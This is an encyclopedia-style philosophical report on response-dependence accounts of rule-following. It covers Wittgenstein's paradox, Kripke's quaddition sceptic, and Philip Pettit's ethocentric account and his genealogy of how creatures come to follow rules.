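# Response-Dependence Accounts of Rule-Following, and Whether They Extend to Artificial Systems

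## What makes a response right or wrong by a rule

In the philosophy of language and mind, response-dependence accounts of rule-following try to explain what makes a response right or wrong by the rule a person is following when they apply a word, continue a series or do a sum. This is hard to explain because people learn rules from a finite number of examples, and any finite set of examples fits indefinitely many rules. According to a response-dependence account, how suitable people would respond in suitable conditions determines which response is right. The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed this idea most fully, and the linguist Esa Itkonen has used it to explain what the rules of a language are. The question of what makes a response right also arises for a calculator, and for a neural network that has learned a regularity from data without anyone programming it in.

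### Following a rule and acting in accord with it

Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, and if the rule is "add 2" they are right. But the formula 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also gives the first four numbers, because the product is zero in each of those places, and it gives 34 in the fifth. Multiplying the product by a suitable constant can make the fifth number anything. So the four numbers leave open what comes next, and a continuation is correct or incorrect only relative to a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) draws a parallel with words: someone who means blue by "blue" applies the word correctly to a US postbox and incorrectly to a ripe tomato, much as someone following "add 2" is right to write 12 after 10 and wrong to write 13. This is why philosophers treat arguments about rules as arguments about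 meaning too.

Following a rule is different from acting in accord with it. Crispin Wright illustrates this with castling, the chess move in which the king and a rook move together, and which is legal only if (among other things) neither piece has moved before. A player who has never heard of castling will never castle, so all their games accord with this rule even though it doesn't guide their play. Conversely, a player who knows the rule may try to castle but absent-mindedly move the king one square instead of two, and so follow the rule without acting in accord with it. As Wright (2012) observes in *Replies Part I*, we can call that move a mistake only because we see it as an attempt to follow the rule. He adds that following a rule, unlike merely acting in accord with it, supplies part of a person's reasons for acting.

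In this report, a person *acts in accord with a rule* when they do what it requires, whether or not it guides them. A person *follows a rule* when it guides what they do, though they may still make mistakes in applying it. The same record of behaviour can fit many different rules, so we cannot tell from the record alone which of them, if any, the person was following.

### Wittgenstein's paradox

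The modern discussion begins with Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), in which a teacher trains a pupil to write number series on command and tests him on numbers up to 1000. When told to continue the "+2" series past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil sincerely replies that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the instruction as the rest of us would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000".

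The teacher will want to say that he *meant* 1002 to follow 1000. But he surely did not think of every step, such as writing 1868 after 1866 or 100036 after 100034. He may answer that he meant the pupil always to write the next number but one, and that all the steps follow from that. Wittgenstein replies that the dispute is about what follows from that sentence at any given step.

Section 201 of the book states the general difficulty. It seems that no rule could determine a course of action, because any course of action can be interpreted as according with the rule. But then any course of action can also be interpreted as conflicting with it, so the words "accord" and "conflict" no longer mark a difference.

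Explaining that "+2" means "write the next number but one" does not fix the interpretation, because the pupil may take the explanation as unexpectedly as he took the order. The same is true of any further explanation. As Wittgenstein puts it, "any interpretation still hangs in the air along with what it interprets".

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein concluded that the regress exposed a misunderstanding, not that there are no rules. He thought that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an *interpretation*", and that this grasp shows in what we call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases. When a person's reasons run out, they just act: "I obey the rule *blindly*." But he also held that thinking one is obeying a rule is different from obeying it. It is hard to explain how people can, at some level, respond without any further reason and still be wrong.

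Wright argues that a second regress would remain even if something had settled what every rule requires. Suppose that following the castling rule means reasoning that the rule permits castling in certain circumstances, that those circumstances obtain, and that I may therefore castle now. That reasoning is an inference, and drawing an inference seems to involve following another rule, modus ponens (from "if P then Q" and "P", conclude "Q"). Following that rule would require another inference, and so on without end, so no finite being could follow any rule. Wright thinks the most promising escape is to deny that all inference is rule-following, though he sees difficulties with this too.

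If people do follow rules, at least some of those rules must be *basic*, meaning that people follow them without a definition or formula to consult. The paradox arises for basic rules because there is no such text to appeal to.

### Kripke's sceptic

Saul Kripke gave the problem its best-known form in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and commentators often credit it to a composite figure, "Kripke's Wittgenstein".

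Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit; the figure is only an example.) Someone now asks you for 68 + 57. You work it out, answer 125 and check the result. A sceptic then tells you that you should have said 5. He does not accuse you of bad arithmetic. He suggests that whenever you used "+" in the past you meant a different function, *quaddition*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out as follows:

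x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Your past sums all fit quaddition as well as addition, because the two functions differ only for numbers you had not yet added. If you meant quaddition, 5 is the answer consistent with your past usage, and by answering 125 you have unknowingly changed what you mean. Kripke calls this hypothesis wild and takes it to be false. But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is.

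The sceptic can raise the same doubt if you say that you learned addition as a method rather than a list of sums. The method might be to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the lot. The sceptic then asks what you meant by "count". Perhaps you meant *quount*, a procedure that agrees with counting on the heaps you have dealt with but departs from it where quaddition departs from addition. This is Wittgenstein's regress of interpretations again, applied to arithmetic.

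The sceptic claims that there is no fact about you that makes it true that you meant addition, not merely that you cannot prove you did. He grants you perfect memory, faultless calculation and access to every fact about your past behaviour and mental life, so ignorance cannot explain your failure to find such a fact. Someone who has forgotten a telephone number, by contrast, lacks knowledge of something definite, which they could look up in a directory.

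The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which 125 might be correct. It is arithmetically correct because it is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic accepts. Whether it is also the correct response to the *sign* "68 + 57", as you use the sign, depends on which function you meant by "+". The sceptic disputes only this second, "meta-linguistic" correctness. He talks about past meaning because he needs words with a settled present meaning to state his case. But if nothing made it true that you meant addition in the past, the same holds for what you mean now.

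Hannah Ginsborg gives considerations about knowledge a larger role in Kripke's argument than most readers do. But *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, a chapter written against her reading, still describes her as taking those considerations to support a conclusion about what facts there are. The disagreement is about how Kripke's argument reaches that conclusion.

Kripke's sceptic considers about ten facts that might make it true that someone means addition by "plus", and rejects them all. They include mental images, a special feeling of meaning addition, the workings of a machine built to add, and the greater simplicity of the hypothesis that the person means addition. Kripke found the conclusion that nobody means anything by any word "insane and intolerable", and his own solution appeals to agreement within a community.

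### Two conditions on an answer

Kripke sets two requirements for any fact proposed in reply to the sceptic. One is the *extension condition*, which requires the fact to single out addition by determining the right answer to every addition problem, such as 125 for 68 + 57, including problems nobody will ever pose. This condition is largely uncontroversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both those who hope to explain meaning in other terms and those who think that hopeless accept that meaningful words have correct and incorrect applications.

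The *guidance condition* is more contentious. Kripke wants the fact to justify your answer of 125, so that it is not just a guess. An account meets the condition if it explains how a follower can tell from the rule what they ought to do, and not only what they will do.

How much the guidance condition adds depends on how one reads it. In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Paul Boghossian (1989) takes the normativity of meaning to be the familiar fact that words have conditions of correct use. A theory then meets the guidance condition if one can read off which uses are correct from the fact that constitutes meaning. This makes the condition very close to the extension condition. On Martin Kusch's much stronger reading, the state that constitutes your meaning addition by a sign must instruct you in using it, and you must be able to cite that state to justify your use. A theory could deliver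 every right answer and still fail this test, because whatever makes the answers right might not guide the person giving them. Anandi Hattiangadi, Åsa Wikforss and others deny that meaning by itself obliges anyone to do anything. Kusch's reading matters most for the difference between following a rule and merely acting in accord with it, since guidance is what the ignorant chess player lacks.

### Kripke's case against dispositions

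The reply that Kripke answers most carefully is that meaning addition is being *disposed* to give sums. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, you were disposed to say 125 before anyone asked you about 68 + 57. Wittgenstein similarly allows that the teacher would have said 1002 if someone had asked him what comes after 1000. Dispositions cover cases that haven't come up before, and they rule out quaddition as Kripke first defined it. Kripke has three objections to this reply.

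Dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before hearing them in full, so you have no disposition to answer with their sum. The sceptic can therefore redefine quaddition so that it matches addition for all pairs of numbers small enough for you to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for all other pairs. Your dispositions fit both functions equally well. The problem also arises outside arithmetic. Boghossian points out that if you mean horse by "horse", the word applies correctly to horses in Imperial Armenia and to any horses there may be on Alpha Centauri.

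Kripke argues that we cannot repair the dispositional account by asking what you would say under ideal conditions, with a longer life and a bigger brain. He says we have no idea what a person with so much extra brain would say, and the change might drive you mad. We could stipulate that the enlarged you successfully carries out your intentions regarding "+", but that assumes you intend to add rather than to quadd, and the sceptic was asking what that intention consists in.

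People are also disposed to make mistakes. Imagine someone who regularly forgets to carry, and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition but does it badly. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she means a different function, for which 28 is the right answer, and she is computing it perfectly. Setting aside the dispositions that produce errors helps only if one can identify them without first deciding that addition is her rule.

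Kripke's last objection is that a disposition concerns what a person *will* do, whereas a rule concerns what the person *should* do. He writes: "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is *normative*, not *descriptive*." If you meant addition, you ought to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, to be true to what you meant, but you may give a different answer because you are tired or careless. Kripke thought almost all the objections to the dispositional account come down to this one.

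The three objections do not seem equally secure. Anyone who accepts only Boghossian's thin reading of normativity can treat the last one as a demand for correctness conditions, which a good enough dispositional theory might supply. Whether the other two succeed depends on whether someone can describe the right conditions for responding without presupposing the rule, and defenders of dispositional theories have proposed more careful versions that aim to do this.

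### The general form of response-dependence

Response-dependence accounts also appeal to how people would respond, and also under selected conditions. Their general form is:

x is C if and only if suitable people would judge x to be C in suitable conditions.

The standard example is colour. Something is red if and only if it would look red to people with normal eyesight in ordinary daylight. Proponents hold that this is true *a priori*, meaning that one can know it by understanding what "red" means, without inspecting any red things. The formula allows for error, since a white wall under a red lamp looks red but is not.

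According to Philip Pettit's *Response-Dependence Theories* (2005), Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts that support a statement of this kind. Wright and Pettit then developed the idea in different directions.

Two restrictions keep the formula from being trivial. First, we must be able to specify the suitable conditions independently of whether people get the answer right. If "suitable conditions" just meant "whatever conditions make people get it right", the formula would hold for almost any concept and explain none of them. Second, as Wright has argued, the responses must partly explain why the concept applies. A thing may be square if and only if it would look square to good observers in good light, but perhaps only because such observers are good at detecting a shape it already has. For red to be response-dependent, a thing must in some sense be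 red because it looks red.

Philosophers disagree about the sense in which redness depends on our responses. On the theory that Johnston explored, redness is a disposition to look red. Johnston came to think that few of our concepts work like this. We ordinarily say that a tomato looks red because it *is* red, but this seems to explain little if being red is just a disposition to look red. On the alternative that Pettit worked out with Frank Jackson, redness may be a physical property, such as the way a surface reflects light of different wavelengths, and it causes things to look red. Our responses explain why the word "red" came to name that property and not another, because people learn the word by relying on the appearances that the property produces.

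For rules, C becomes something like "the right way to go on". The number 125 is the right answer to "68 + 57" if and only if suitable people would judge it right in suitable conditions. Someone can then answer blindly in Wittgenstein's sense, with no further reason for the answer, and still be mistaken, because they may answer differently when rested, attentive and well placed to judge. This is an advantage over identifying the rule with whatever a person is disposed to say. But nobody in realistic conditions will judge a sum too long to read out, and defining "suitable" as "such that people add correctly" would assume the correctness that the sceptic asks us to explain. The formula also does not specify whose judgement counts, or explain why a person who is about to answer should care what anyone would judge.

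## Pettit's account: examples, inclinations and favourable conditions

Philip Pettit set out his account in two papers, *The Reality of Rule-Following* (1990) and *Realism and Response-Dependence* (1991), and developed it in a book, *The Common Mind* (1993, second edition 1996), and in the essays of *Rules, Reasons, and Norms* (2002). He calls the account *ethocentric*, from the Greek *ethos*, meaning habit or practice, because it explains rules by people's habits of response and their practices of correcting those responses. Pettit recalls in *Pettit's Wittgenstein* that when he used to offer the account as an interpretation of Wittgenstein, people objected that Wittgenstein was more sophisticated than that. When he began to present it as his own, they objected that it was all in Wittgenstein.

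### What the account has to explain

Pettit holds that people follow a rule only if they intentionally conform to it, or try to, so that their beliefs and desires explain what they do. In *Rules, Meaning and Intention*, Boghossian (2005) points out that this makes Pettit's problem different from Kripke's. Kripke's sceptic doubts that anything gives content even to thoughts. If thoughts got their content from rules, and following a rule required an intention, which is itself a thought with content, each would depend on the other. Pettit avoids this circle by assuming that a creature can have beliefs, desires and intentions before it follows any rules, and that the words of a public language depend on rules but the contents of the mind do not. He therefore leaves the sceptic's doubt about thought unanswered, and Boghossian wonders whether any special problem about rules remains once Pettit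 has taken intentions for granted.

Pettit thinks a problem remains, because it is hard to see how one thing could meet two demands. A rule must settle the right response in indefinitely many cases, whatever its follower is inclined to say. The follower must also be able to tell directly, though not infallibly, what the rule requires. We might think of the rule for addition as an infinite set of triples such as (68, 57, 125). That set settles every case, but no finite mind can survey it. Or we might think of the rule as an abstract instruction to give the sum of any two numbers. That is short enough to hold in mind, but Pettit finds it unclear how anyone gets in touch with such an abstract object. The two demands are close to Kripke's extension and guidance conditions.

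Definitions only partly explain how people follow rules. One can define multiplying *m* by *n* as adding up *n* copies of *m*, and check a product against that definition. But the check relies on addition, and people eventually reach a word for which they have no definition. Pettit concentrates on these basic cases, such as judging whether something is a tool, a game, the sum of two numbers, red, or regular in shape. A property can be basic for most people but not for experts, who may have a definition of it, but the experts' definitions also eventually rely on words they have no definition for.

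Pettit also distinguishes his problem from what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If someone sometimes takes a fight for a game, the disjunction problem is to explain why we say they have misjudged a fight, rather than correctly judged it to be a game-or-a-fight. This problem arises for any simple animal or robot that represents its surroundings, and a solution would show which of its representations are correct. Pettit also wants to know how the difference between correct and incorrect could guide someone who is trying to be correct.

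### From examples to a rule

Pettit's answer has three steps, the first of which is to distinguish two relations between examples and rules. Suppose a child hears people use the word "blue" of a summer sky, a pair of jeans and a cornflower. These things fit the rule for "blue", but they also fit the rule for "blue or a lemon" and indefinitely many others. In Pettit's terms they *instantiate* all of these rules, regardless of anyone's point of view. But they *exemplify* a rule only for a particular person, and for that person they may exemplify just one. Similarly, a paint card is rectangular and made of card, but to a customer choosing paint it is an example of a colour.

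The second step explains how examples can exemplify one rule for someone. The examples produce an inclination to go on in a certain way. After a few examples, the child is inclined to call a bluebell blue and not to call a lemon blue. She need not be able to describe what the blue things have in common. She also does not have to draw conclusions from her own inclination, because the bluebell simply looks the same colour as the jeans did. Through the inclination, the examples come to stand for one of the many rules they fit.

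In the third step, Pettit says that the rule is whichever one the inclination matches in the actual world when conditions are favourable. In other conditions, the inclination can lead the child to misapply the word. If the rule were simply whatever the inclination matched, anything she was inclined to call blue would be blue, and she could never be wrong. Pettit argues in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following* that nobody could count as trying to conform to such a rule, because trying implies that one may fail.

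### A disagreement about a coat

Suppose Anna sees a coat at night under an old sodium street lamp that gives orange-yellow light of almost a single wavelength, and says the coat is black. Ben, who saw the same coat by a window that afternoon, says it is blue. Both learned their colour words from the usual examples, and both are sincere.

People who share a language usually assume that a basic word like "blue" refers to the same property for all of them, and that each of them can generally recognise it. Anna and Ben could drop these assumptions and conclude that each has their own use of the word. If they keep them, at least one of them is mistaken, even though both know what "blue" means. According to Pettit, they can then explain the disagreement only by supposing that something has interfered with somebody's judgement. It may have restricted the evidence, as darkness or distance does,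 or distorted the person's perception of it, as colour blindness does.

So they look for a factor that was present for only one of them and could plausibly have had this effect. Perhaps Anna was tired, or stood further away, or was misled by the lamp. They bring the coat indoors, and now both say it is blue. When Anna goes back out under the lamp, her jeans, which she called blue at breakfast, look black to both of them. Moving closer to the jeans makes no difference, and neither does a good night's sleep. The lamp best explains the disagreement, so they discount what Anna said under it. The coat was blue all along, and she was mistaken.

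Anna could have done much of this without Ben. Her judgement the next morning would have conflicted with her judgement the night before, and she could have asked what had changed. Pettit thinks it conceivable, but unlikely, that someone could come to follow a rule by this kind of self-correction alone. With or without Ben, the rule Anna follows in using "blue" is the one her inclination reveals when nothing like the lamp is interfering with it. That was already her rule when she stood under the lamp, so although she said "black" blindly, in Wittgenstein's sense, she was wrong by the rule she was trying to follow.

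This is also Pettit's reply to the complaint that a disposition moves people without guiding them. A person who had only an inclination to say "blue" would say it. Anna is also ready to distrust her inclination, so she can look at the coat again and try to get its colour right. Whether this counts as guidance depends on how demanding the guidance condition is. Anna can defend her verdict by saying that the coat looks blue and that the light is good, but she can't point to anything that instructs her to call such things blue, which Kusch's strong reading of the condition seems to require.

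Some disagreements never end this way, and Pettit does not claim that all of them must. People may agree to set a case aside and say that there is no telling who is right. Each side may go on believing that an undiscovered factor is misleading the other. Or they may decide that the property, like baldness, has no definite boundary at that point. Two people who have argued for years, in every kind of light, about whether a turquoise vase is blue or green might reasonably come to that last view.

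### Favourable conditions without a list

Response-dependence accounts usually specify their "suitable conditions" with a short list, such as normal eyesight and ordinary daylight. Pettit doesn't use a list. Any list would probably be incomplete, since nobody in 1800 could have known to exclude sodium lamps. It would also have to change from word to word. Boghossian observes that people judge the shape of a large object best from some way off and its texture from close up. The obvious general formula, that conditions are favourable when they lead people to the right answer, would make the account trivial.

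Instead, Pettit identifies the conditions through the practice Anna and Ben were engaged in. In a passage Boghossian quotes from *Rules, Reasons, and Norms*, Pettit proposes roughly this test. A factor is unfavourable if treating it as a disturbance or a limitation would maximise people's expected long-term convergence in using the word for the property that the word currently ascribes. Pettit adds that these people should not differ in relevant background beliefs. For example, if Ben wrongly believes that the window glass has a blue tint, he may refuse to call the coat blue even though he sees it perfectly well.

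Pettit asks which factors people would be right to discount, given what they are trying to do, rather than which ones they actually discount. A factor may therefore distort judgements for centuries before anyone notices it. The convergence must also be long-term, so a majority view at one moment is not decisive.

The test also requires that people go on ascribing the same property, because agreement alone is too easy to get. If everyone judged coats only under sodium lamps, they would agree very well, since they would have fewer colours to tell apart and would all call blue coats black. But they would no longer be picking out the property they now call "blue". *Response-Dependence Theories*, Pettit's encyclopedia entry, makes a similar point in terms of intentions. It says that speakers jointly intend to pick out one objective property, and it counts as favourable the conditions that let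 them satisfy that intention best. Boghossian suspects that the same-property requirement is circular, since we may need to know which conditions are favourable before we can know which property a word ascribes.

Nobody can work out by reflection alone which factors pass the test. Tracy Bowell, in *Wittgenstein, Grammar and Response-Dependence*, notes that a theorist needs to know something about which judgements speakers discount, such as those made in the dark, by colour-blind people, or under the influence of hallucinogens. Speakers seldom notice that they depend on good conditions until something disrupts those conditions, such as the ash cloud from a volcano in Bowell's example.

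### Why the biconditional is a priori

Pettit's account leads to a biconditional for each basic property. For blue it is:

x is blue if and only if x is disposed to look blue to competent observers in favourable conditions.

According to Pettit's 1991 paper, as reported in *Are Moral Reasons Response-Dependent?*, observers in the right conditions cannot be in error about what is blue, because whatever looks blue to them is blue. They also cannot be ignorant, because anything blue that they look at will look blue to them.

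Pettit (2003) defends the corresponding claim about red as, in an important sense, a priori. The reasoning starts from how people use such words:

1. People learn "blue" from examples, and they rely on how things look when they apply it to new cases.
2. They intend the word to name an objective property that others can detect too.
3. To carry out that intention they discount some appearances and trust the rest.
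4. So the property that the word names is the one responsible for the appearances that remain after all the right discounting.
5. So anything with that property will look blue when there is nothing to discount, and anything that looks blue in those conditions has the property.

These steps require only reflection on how the word is used, not an examination of blue things. Pettit argues that such reflection should make the biconditional clear. He says that the conditions that explain why "red" names redness must reflect the conditions a person has to meet to master the word. Someone who was not disposed to call things red when they looked red and there was no reason to suspect interference would hardly count as understanding the word.

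Ordinary speakers need not have formulated the biconditional, or even believe it. Bowell describes such statements, which philosophers call *basic equations*, as theorists' tools for describing a practice. A speaker who thought hard enough about the practice could work one out, but children learn "blue" without doing so. People can know a priori that a thing's being blue goes together with its looking blue in whatever conditions turn out to be favourable, but they had to discover facts about lamps and eyes, such as that sodium light hides the colour of a coat.

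### Why redness is not a fact about us

In *Response-Dependence without Tears* (2002), Frank Jackson and Pettit hold that our responses explain only how the word "red" got its reference. Even if we can know a priori that red things look red to us in good conditions, they argue, it does not follow that being red consists in looking red to us. *Response-Dependence Theories* makes the point with the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's distinction between *semantics*, which pairs words with things in the world, and *meta-semantics*, which explains why the pairings are as they are. The semantics of "red" need mention only a physical property of surfaces, and human responses belong to the meta-semantics.

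Suppose that the police use the name "Jack" for whoever committed a certain murder. They know before investigating that if one person did it, Jack did it. It doesn't follow that being Jack consists in having committed the murder, since Jack existed before the crime and might not have committed it. The murder explains why the name refers to him. In the same way, the looks of tomatoes and fire engines explain why "red" refers to a certain property of their surfaces, though the property doesn't consist in looking a certain way.

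The two views of redness have different implications if human eyes change overnight, so that ripe tomatoes look to everyone the way limes do now. If redness were the disposition to look red to normal people, whoever they were, tomatoes would stop being red even though they had not changed. Pettit can say that they are still red. The word as we now use it refers to the property that *actually* produces the familiar look, and *Response-Dependence Theories* allows that "red" may keep that reference when we talk about imaginary situations. People with the new eyes might start using the word for a different property, but then they would have changed its meaning. This is why Pettit's third step includes the phrase "in the actual world".

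Bowell expresses the same idea by saying that our responses are responsible for things *counting as* "yellow", not for their *being* yellow. If people had never existed, lemons would have had the same surfaces they have now, but nobody would have called them yellow.

### From colours to all basic concepts

Little in Pettit's argument is specific to colour. The argument requires a word that people learn from examples without a definition, an inclination that the examples produce, and an intention to use the word for something that others can detect. The same is true of "game", "tool" and "regular in shape", so Pettit takes every basic property to satisfy a biconditional of the same form. On his account, for example, something is a game if and only if it is disposed to strike competent people as a game when nothing is hindering their judgement. Defined concepts connect to responses indirectly,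 through the basic concepts in their definitions.

This makes response-dependence much less distinctive for Pettit than for Wright. Wright might deny that "square" is response-dependent, on the grounds that good observers merely detect a thing's shape. Pettit agrees that they detect the shape, but he thinks they detect colours as well. Whenever people lack a definition of "square", he would count their concept as response-dependent for the same reason as "red". His claim is about how people acquire a concept, and it leaves open whether the property is superficial or fundamental.

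Pettit means the account to cover addition too. The woman who forgets to carry answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. On Pettit's account, her answer conflicts with those of other competent people, and probably with her own when she works the sum out with counters. She and the others will look for what went wrong and find the step she left out. If leaving out that step is the kind of factor that people ought to discount, then 28 was a mistake, because her inclination when she includes the step leads to 38. Pettit doesn't have to assume at the start that her rule is addition, provided that his test for unfavourable factors works without that assumption.

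Very large numbers are a harder case. No one has any inclination about the sum of two numbers too long to read out, and removing hindrances such as haste or bad light will not produce one. Boghossian complains that Pettit does not address this part of Kripke's argument. The analogy with colour helps little here, because anyone who can see a coat in good light can judge its colour, whereas almost all sums involve numbers too large for anyone to add.

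### Pettit's defence of realism

Pettit wants to keep the ordinary belief that there are facts about which rules people follow and what those rules require. He contrasts this with the position Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein. As Pettit describes it, saying that someone is following a rule gives them a kind of honorary title. It expresses approval because their answers conform to the community's, and doesn't report that they are controlling their responses in order to conform to anything.

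Pettit's account relies so heavily on human habits and practices that it too might seem to turn properties into human inventions. He answers that people *discover* basic properties through those habits and practices. The way people handle disagreements supports him. If Anna and Ben had wanted only to agree about the coat, they could have tossed a coin. They took it indoors because they thought there was something to find out. Pettit interprets deference to the majority in the same way. Someone who finds that everybody else sees a different colour has reason to suspect their own eyesight, and may change their mind for that reason and not just to fit in. He makes an exception for matters of more or less arbitrary convention, such as whether a telephone booth counts as a box, where the majority cannot be wrong.

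Another worry, which Pettit takes from Wright, is that properties accessible through human responses may matter only to human beings. This is true of some properties, since what makes food tasty to people may explain little except why they eat it. But solidity, which people also pick out without a definition, has a much wider role. People can detect it by more than one sense, many other animals can detect it, and it affects what happens when one stone hits another with no creature present.

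The biconditional raises the most serious difficulty for a realist. Realists usually think that the whole of humanity could be wrong about how things are, but if blue things are just those that look blue to competent observers in favourable conditions, it may seem that people in general cannot be wrong about what is blue. Pettit replies that no individual or group can be certain that its conditions are favourable, because people may not recognise a hindrance when it is present, and new kinds of hindrance are always likely to turn up. A hindrance that becomes obvious only later may therefore lead even a whole generation to miss a basic property or mistake something else for it.

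His example is violet. He cites a 2021 suggestion by Allen Tager and colleagues that continuing human evolution has made people more sensitive to violet. Earlier generations would have missed the colour, which would explain why it appeared in paintings only from the 1860s. The evidence is weak, because new violet pigments went on sale at about the same time and could explain the paintings without any change in eyesight. Even if the suggestion is right, it is a case of ignorance more than error, because people who could not see violet properly would have overlooked violet things but need not have described them falsely. But Pettit only needs such cases to be possible, and Anna's mistake under the lamp shows how everyone could share an error. They would all have been wrong about the coat if they had looked at it only at night.

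Pettit's realism is limited, because the biconditional rules out the possibility that competent observers, free from every hindrance, could be wrong about whether something is blue. Some realists would insist that this is possible. Pettit thinks that excluding it weakens realism only slightly, because nobody can ever be sure that every hindrance has gone. The guarantee that such observers are right also covers only basic properties. People work out the age of a fossil, for example, from theory and measurement, and they can all get it wrong however good the light is.

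## Pettit's later account: how creatures could come to follow rules

Anna and Ben could argue about the coat only because they already assumed that they both used "blue" for the same property and could generally recognise it. In his 2023 chapter *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, Pettit asks how creatures who could not yet follow any rule might come to make such assumptions. The chapter is partly a reply to Alexander Miller, who had suggested that Pettit's earlier account was circular.

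A genealogy of this kind is a thought experiment, not a history. Pettit models his on David Lewis's account of convention. Lewis imagined creatures like us who have no conventions and must decide which side of the road to take when they meet. Each does what worked last time, or whatever seems obvious. After a while everyone keeps to one side and expects others to do the same, so they have a convention without having started from the idea of one.

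Pettit imagines creatures he calls *humanoids*, which are like human beings except that they cannot follow rules. He assumes that they act together for shared goals and deliberately teach their young, because there is independent evidence that human beings do both. He then argues that such creatures would be "robustly likely" to start following rules, meaning that it would not take a lucky accident. If he is right, the ability to follow rules need not be mysterious, and we may follow rules in the same way the humanoids would.

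### Active and standby control

People follow a rule, in Pettit's sense, only if they control their responses so as to conform to it. Even an air-conditioning system exercises control, since it keeps a room's temperature within set limits whether hot or cold air comes in, although it may break down. A person following a rule has control that is robust and fallible in the same way, but also exercises it consciously and intentionally, and can see that the attempt may fail.

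Pettit's account also covers rule-following by habit. Someone slicing tomatoes for a salad does not usually try to make sure that they are tomatoes. Pettit says that control can be *active*, when a person makes a conscious effort to get something right, or *standby*, when the person acts out of habit but is ready to step in. He compares standby control to a cowboy riding behind a herd. The cattle find their own way and the cowboy may not have to do anything all day, but he controls where they go because he would notice an animal straying and turn it back. Similarly, someone may bite into what they took for a tomato, find that it tastes like a pepper, and stop to look at it properly. They were following the rule for "tomato" all along if they were ready to do this.

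Standby control therefore depends on the capacity for active control, and Pettit sets out to explain that capacity. With a basic rule, active control cannot consist in consulting a definition. Pettit compares applying such a rule to tying a shoelace. A child who is learning has to move her fingers first one way and then another. Later she ties the lace intentionally, without intentionally doing anything else in order to tie it. Applying a basic rule is intentional in the same direct way. To apply rules like this, the humanoids need something to aim at and some way of recognising that they might miss it.

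### The pigeon and the robot

Some patterns come with a formula. In the Fibonacci series 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it:

xₙ = xₙ₋₁ + xₙ₋₂

This formula, like the definition of multiplication, helps only those who can already recognise a sum. So Pettit concludes that creatures must be able to pick up some patterns without a formula.

Many animals can do this. A dog learns to expect an outing when it hears "Walk" in any voice or accent. A pigeon that has received food for pecking at triangular doors will peck at other triangular doors, even ones that differ in colour and other ways. Pettit calls this being *sensitized* to a pattern. Something in the pigeon's brain presumably plays the same role as the formula for the Fibonacci series, but the pigeon does not consult it.

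Pettit is willing to say that the pigeon believes that a door is triangular, or that it has some equivalent property. He holds the functionalist view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, which is roughly to respond to how things are and combine with the creature's desires to produce suitable action. The pigeon wants food, registers a triangular door and pecks. By the same standard, he says, a simple robot built to identify triangular doors and do something like pecking at them would have beliefs, because it would have a goal and adjust its behaviour to how it represented its situation. Pettit therefore treats the living creature and the machine alike, accepting that both have beliefs while denying that either follows rules.

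They don't grasp triangularity as something to aim at. In *Pettit's Wittgenstein*, Pettit explains this with a medieval distinction, using a pigeon that pecks at pear-shaped boxes instead. Whenever the pigeon meets a pear-shaped box, it believes of that box that it offers a way to food. But it lacks the general belief that pear-shaped boxes do, because it has no idea of that shape as a kind. It is only disposed to form the particular beliefs one at a time.

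Put differently, the property is represented *in* the pigeon but not *for* it. A state of the pigeon represents the shape, and an observer can cite that state to explain why it pecks. But the pigeon cannot turn its attention to the shape, wonder whether this door really has it, or decide to be more careful. Teaching it to make a noise would not give it these abilities. Pettit imagines a pigeon trained to utter "troor" whenever it forms the belief that a door is triangular. We could learn from the noise that the door was triangular, but the pigeon would not be using it to say so.

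The pigeon also shows why Pettit separates his problem from Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose it pecks at a door with one rounded corner. It may have mistaken the door for a triangle, or its inner state may represent both triangles and near-triangles, in which case it made no mistake. A theory of representation ought to settle which is right, and the same question arises about the robot. Suppose a good theory implies that the state represents only triangles, so the peck was an error. The pigeon was still not trying to peck only at triangles, and the theory gives it no guidance for its next peck. A theory might therefore meet Kripke's extension condition for a robot without doing anything to meet his guidance condition.

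### Joint action and the word "tigroo"

Humanoids, like human beings, act together when they all plainly want the same result, they need one another to achieve it, and there is an obvious plan. If people on a beach see a swimmer in trouble, they may form a chain into the water. Pettit relies on the psychologist Michael Tomasello for evidence that this readiness to cooperate is characteristic of our species. Tomasello argues that between about 400,000 and 150,000 years ago our ancestors had to forage and hunt together or die alone, so natural selection would have favoured cooperators. He also reports that children between one and three roll balls back and forth, build towers together and expect a partner to stay committed until the game is over, and that other primates generally do not behave this way.

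A pigeon can look for food without thinking of a kind of food, because its desire becomes specific only when a suitable object turns up. Humanoids planning a hunt have to decide what kind of animal to go after before they have seen one. Each must also suppose that the others have the same kind in mind, and that the others suppose this of him or her. The kind thus becomes an object of attention for them, as it was not for the pigeon, and they can have beliefs about it, for example that it is the one their companions want to hunt today.

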